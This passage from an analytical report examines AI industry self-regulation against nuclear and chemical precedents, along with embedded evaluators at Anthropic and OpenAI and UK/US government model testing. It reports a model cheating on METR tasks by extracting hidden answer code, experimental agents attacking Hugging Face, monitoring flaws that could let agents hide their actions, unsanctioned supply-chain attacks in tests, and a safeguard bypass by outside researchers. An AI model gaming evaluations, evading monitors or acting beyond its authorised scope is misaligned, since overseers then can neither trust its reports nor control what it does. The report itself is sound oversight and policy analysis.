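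Most chemical companies, unlike nuclear power companies, did not join, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members, and they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry. They counted a facility as dirty for its type if it released more than expected.

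Companies with dirty facilities were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox looked only at how companies changed after joining or leaving, they found no clear effect, but few companies had done either. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme did harm, and are more confident that it did not help.

Companies that join a programme may differ from those that stay out in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relied partly on companies joining with all their plants at once. For example, political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join, bringing in the owner's Louisiana plant too. If pollution in Louisiana then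 changes, the programme is a likely cause, provided the pressure in New Jersey did not affect the Louisiana plant in some other way.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of reductions.

Membership in Responsible Care may have relieved the pressure on chemical companies to improve. According to research reviewed in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020), regulators tend to inspect participants in voluntary programmes less often and shift their attention to non-participants. Responsible Care also seems to have eased the problem that led companies to create it, which was that one company's accident harmed the others.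 *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that accidents did less of this harm after the programme began. A trade association that can protect its members' reputations without reducing their pollution has less reason to insist that they reduce it.

The record on accidents is better. Estimates for the same period suggest that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. A company that has an explosion loses its own equipment and production, so it has more reason to follow good advice about accidents than about pollution, most of which harms other people.

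### What outside certification added

From 2005, the association required outside auditors to certify its members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

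The auditors' task may explain the disappointing result on emissions. They certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. Similarly, an AI auditor could certify that a developer has a procedure for testing its bioweapon filters even if the filters are easy to break.

### The Frontier Model Forum

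Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. According to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), all the major frontier developers except xAI were members in April 2026. Membership is voluntary, and the Forum has no power to inspect or punish its members.

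| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | Every US nuclear operator (27 members in 2007) | A minority of chemical companies, including many of the largest | Most of the leading developers |
| Who checks the members? | Visiting teams that include staff from other operators | Each company checks itself | Each company checks itself, apart from any outside assessment it arranges or the law requires |
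| What can the body do to a bad performer? | Go to its board; suspend it, which could cost it its insurance | Expel it, which the association never did | Nothing beyond persuasion |
| What can a regulator do? | Close the plant | Enforce pollution law, but not the codes | Impose fines in California; restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

Nuclear power and chemicals are only two cases, and they differ in several ways, so nobody can tell how much each difference mattered. King and Lenox point to the smaller number of nuclear operators, the weaker competition between them, and the NRC. They suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to recognise poor performance and have no stake in hiding it. King later drew a similar conclusion about voluntary programmes in general. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*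 says that the effective ones rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and have someone impartial check compliance.

Like INPO, the Forum has few members, and their work is similar enough for them to understand one another's mistakes. They also share a reputation to some extent, so people who read about OpenAI's escaped agents may well want stricter rules for Anthropic too. But a scandal at one developer can send customers to its rivals, while an electric utility in 1979 had little chance of winning another utility's customers.

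That rivalry would make peer inspection awkward. Suppose the Forum sent 15 people, mostly from competing developers, to test for two weeks how well OpenAI contains its experimental agents. They would understand what they saw better than almost any official, but some of it would be valuable to their employers. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. AI developers could make the same promise, but it would be harder to keep in a business where a training method can be worth billions of dollars. The Forum could still use independent specialists as inspectors and show their ratings to all its members' chief executives.

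A bad rating might embarrass a developer into making cheap improvements, but it would probably not persuade one to delay an important model, because the Forum has no insurer or licensing agency behind it. California's proposed power to shut down dangerous models would be the nearest American equivalent of the NRC's power to close a plant. Competition law is another obstacle. King and Lenox note that it often limits an industry's ability to punish companies that break a collective agreement, and an agreement among rivals to hold back products could attract similar scrutiny.

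### A FINRA for AI

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, wants Congress to give the Forum the powers it lacks. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms must join to trade securities for customers. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve its important rules. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

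In the AI version, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join the Forum. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If those results were inadequate, it would have to improve its safeguards or withhold the model. The Forum could suspend a model released in breach of the rules and fine the developer, and the agency might be able to sue if the Forum failed to act.

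Compulsory membership would address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause, which was that less careful rivals would carry on. Thomas argues that no developer would lose out by investing in safety, because all would have to meet the same standard. But the standard would bind only developers within reach of American law. A Chinese company that did not operate in the United States could ignore the Forum, and its American rivals could still cite it to argue for weaker rules.

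Thomas also suggests that the Forum could regulate developers' procedures, because an auditor can verify procedures more easily than results. The certification studies are a reason to be wary of this. For example, a rule that developers must spend 500 hours attacking their filters is easy to check, but it needs to be paired with a rule about how well the filters must withstand attacks.

The obvious danger is capture, in which the companies control the body meant to oversee them. Every developer would have a seat on the Forum's board and could lend the Forum staff to help write the audit rules. Thomas would add independent directors, approved by the agency. With a dozen developers, the board would need at least 13 of these directors for an independent majority, which the SEC currently requires at bodies like FINRA.

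Financial self-regulation has failed in this way before. In 1994, researchers reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more public representation on the governing board. Thomas replies that every form of regulation is vulnerable to capture. He adds that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, which his scheme would replace with a public process. The public process is an advantage, but the companies could keep lobbying privately as well. A dozen developers would be easier to watch than 3,000 brokers, but each would have far more political influence than a typical brokerage.

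Established developers could also write rules that keep newcomers out. Thomas considers this a minor problem because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to build, so the cost of compliance would hardly matter. He also expects public comment and the agency's review to catch rules designed to block competitors. His argument about cost applies less well to rules that assume all developers work the same way. If the Forum required developers to be able to switch off any model after release, for example, a company that lets users download its models could not comply however much it spent. Established developers might support such a rule for good safety reasons and still benefit from it, and the agency would have to decide whether the added safety justified excluding the newcomer.

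INPO faces a milder version of this problem with companies designing new kinds of reactor. It has set up a committee to hear their concerns and consider changing its methods, but has had little contact with some of them, especially those working on very small reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

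## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The Frontier Model Forum has no inspectors to send into its members' offices, but developers can invite outsiders themselves. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they would have embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. Before that, outsiders had mostly tested models remotely, under confidentiality agreements and sometimes in a hurry.

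### Testing from a distance

OpenAI says outside groups have tested early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined risks such as hacking, deception and help with planning laboratory work. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

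In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model and to a version without safeguards, let it read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and answered a questionnaire. METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work.

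The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of scores OpenAI had supplied from other tests.

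OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it says their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

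METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught the misbehavior and told METR about it. But METR said that if the next model misbehaved less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to evade the company's monitoring. According to METR, outsiders cannot tell which from tests before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

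Some developers had already given METR part of that access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies including Google and Meta let it test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information could appear in the public report. Separately, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

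### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders had a different kind of claim to check, which was OpenAI's account of what its agents had done and why. OpenAI commissioned an investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three therefore had at most 18 working days between them. METR does not accept payment from developers, so OpenAI's influence presumably came from controlling access rather than from paying a fee.

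The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He added that researchers lack good ways to understand what a large group of agents is doing and trying to achieve.

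The public got an account of the attack from someone other than OpenAI. It also learned that competent people with access to the records could not be sure they had understood them. A six-day investigation of one attack could not show how many others there had been.

A second exercise overlapped with the investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

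The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators were not free to disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. A customer who read it would therefore know that the monitoring had been weak in July, but would have to rely on OpenAI's claim that it was stronger by October.

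### Promises in September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that the evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. They would examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to giving this access regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

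At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Accord's promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator is weaker than Amodei's, because it does not specify who chooses the auditor, how much the auditor sees or what the auditor may publish. A company could arguably keep the promise by hiring a consultancy for a short, confidential review. Because the Accord is voluntary, no court would have to decide whether that was enough.

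The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

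Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed from reports, not to approve their full text. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, since evaluators may learn training methods that a rival would pay a great deal for. Unfortunately, the same information often shows how dangerous a model is. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

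### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day, Anthropic announced that it had let in a team of six from METR. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

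Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a large improvement on the GPT-5.6 Sol contract, under which OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion altogether.

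METR is the only evaluator on the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

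Anthropic says it starts new evaluators on restrictive terms because they first need to learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. But the company under review then decides whether its reviewer gets less restrictive terms, so an evaluator that wants them has a reason to be agreeable even if it takes no money.

Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and assess whether they behave as intended. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Among other conditions, Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its consultants may still hope to sell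 Anthropic other services.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with four organisations, each with a different task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the terms.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it if they did.

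METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR can set its own priorities within the run and examine the model at several points during training. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

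Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but if Goodfire also vouched for their safety, it would be judging its own work.

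OpenAI's rules on interviews are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true.

Suppose an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring had been off for a weekend. If Apollo could see the gap in the logs, it could report it. If Apollo had no access to those logs and OpenAI declined to attest to the gap, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken and an assessor's report should not repeat office rumors. But readers would be unable to tell whether the missing information was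 trivial.

OpenAI can similarly ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls its report too, subject to redactions, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models matter because experimental models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that the assessor cannot settle with OpenAI's managers.

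OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures, a disclosure period before publication, and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before they take a job that could create a conflict.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | METR chooses its methods and criteria | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope; METR sets its own priorities within it |
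| Who assesses? | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo; others from Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Who chooses and pays the assessor? | Anthropic chooses; METR refuses payment from developers | OpenAI chooses, and also approves Transluce's individual staff; METR and Transluce take no payment |
| What may the assessor see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exceptions | Selected models, records and staff, which differ by assessor |
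| What do they publish? | METR's own findings, minus redactions in set categories | The assessors' findings, minus redactions; Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides; Transluce can raise disputes with a board committee |

### Less than an employee sees

Several researchers said that OpenAI's programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. She said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

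Whether assessors can read Slack is a good test of the promise. Old messages might show that an engineer objected and a manager overruled her, which the company could leave out of a release report written for others. An assessor who sees only the documents and staff that OpenAI approves will probably learn only about problems the company already knows it has to explain.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that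 plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, is harsher and argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what the assessors examine. By that standard, Anthropic's arrangement is not fully independent either, since Anthropic also chose its evaluator and set the exceptions. But METR's staff at Anthropic can follow a lead without first asking which documents and people are available, which is probably the most important difference between the two programmes.

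### Six people and a whole company

Both companies choose their assessors and could decline to renew the arrangement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR lacks the staff and independence to be a meaningful check.

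METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would generally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated. Rules that strict for AI evaluators might exclude many qualified people, as would long waiting periods between jobs, but they would make the remaining evaluators easier to trust.

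In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said they would receive as many documents as any employee and could spend most of their time keeping up. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

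A small team can still catch many problems if it chooses what to examine and the company cannot predict the choice. A developer that knows an evaluator might open any incident file has to keep all of them accurate. The team is much less useful for showing that nothing is wrong. If six people read a random 5% of the incident reports, they would have only a 5% chance of seeing the one that mattered, unless something else led them to it. METR's position at Anthropic has some features of the third of Brundage's four assurance levels, but METR does not have the authority to look everywhere.

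### What METR found at Anthropic

By late November, the embedded teams had published little because most had barely started. The best evidence of what deep access can produce comes from a separate project at Anthropic, in which METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The project ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from METR. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

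METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

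METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It gave little weight to Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An evaluator who tested only public models could not have made that correction.

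METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

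The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An embedded evaluator should be able to do what METR did here, which was to compare the company's internal statements with its public ones and report the difference.

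METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February Risk Report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. These two reviews are some evidence that METR's ties to Anthropic have not made it uncritical. They are weaker evidence about what METR would do if it had to call a model too dangerous to use, because a dispute over a survey has little consequence for Anthropic.

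Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning on the speed-up. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

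Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. This argument is plausible for a training method that rivals could copy, but outsiders cannot easily judge whether a redaction was necessary without seeing what was redacted.

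METR's social ties to the companies therefore matter more when a developer redacts more, because readers who see only the conclusion have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. A second evaluator with the same access and no connection to METR could check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. As of the October announcement, no other evaluator had that access at Anthropic.

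## Government testing of models in the United Kingdom and the United States

The British and American governments employ people to test frontier models, but like evaluators embedded in a company, these testers need the developer's invitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, work under voluntary agreements with developers, and neither can stop a release. The US government used an export law to force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

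### How the institutes test

The two institutes, which both had "Safety" in their names at the time, agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December, according to AISI's index of its work.

Google, Microsoft and xAI have since joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI access to their models, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported. CAISI's pre-release tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). AISI covers these areas and several others, including whether models would sabotage safety research and how well companies monitor their own agents.

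In a pre-release test, the developer gives the institute access to the model, sometimes with safeguards switched off. The testers measure what the model can do, try to get past its safeguards, and tell the developer about the weaknesses they find. The developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model.

AISI publishes many of its results. Some of CAISI's opinions reach the public through the companies it tests. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that CAISI researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That summary may be accurate, but it omits how long the researchers tested the safeguards and which ones, if any, they got past.

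The institutes can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

### What AISI found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Within two weeks, AISI published its own assessment, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

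AISI first gave Mythos Preview short security puzzles at several levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at these 73% of the time, averaged over five runs.

The second part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

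The simulated network had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Ten attempts is also a small sample, and 3 successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The score depends on how much computing the testers pay for. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), so an attacker with a larger budget might do better than AISI did.

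Mythos Preview failed the industrial simulation in April. Within months, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so the earlier failure was no longer a reason for reassurance.

### What outsiders learned from AISI

A developer that calls its own model dangerously capable might be warning the public or advertising. AISI had no model to sell, and it broadly confirmed that Mythos Preview was a step up. It also runs the same tests on rival developers' models, a comparison that no company can make for itself. Anthropic's lead was short. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's figure in April was 73%, so the two sets of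 results are not directly comparable.

GPT-6 Astra provides a more direct comparison with a system card. In the card, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on.)

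Both findings could be true, because a model can behave better on ordinary coding work and worse on a hacking task. But anyone who read only the system card would have expected Astra to be generally safer than Sol, and AISI found a dangerous exception. OpenAI had cautioned on 9 September that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable.

### The executive order of June 2026

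On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that sets out the federal approach. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary scheme based on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

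A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

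The scheme covers only models that are good at hacking. A model that could help with biological weapons but was mediocre at cyberattacks would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. Outsiders cannot check the threshold because the benchmark is classified. The order also does not specify what should happen if officials object to what they find during the 30 days, though presumably they can ask the developer to wait.

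At least one developer had already complied with such a request. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in late June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a developer, evidently the same one, that released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were.

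### Two models offline for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

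On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

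On 26 June, the US Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In its letter lifting the controls, the department cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, agree release procedures with the government, and disclose malicious use. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

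The order of 2 June disclaimed compulsory licensing, and ten days later the government imposed a licence. The disclaimer covers only the order's own scheme, and Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the licence is legally less contradictory than it seems. But this use of the act was new. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access. One of Anthropic's customers has sued, arguing that Commerce exceeded its authority.

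### What the government was looking for

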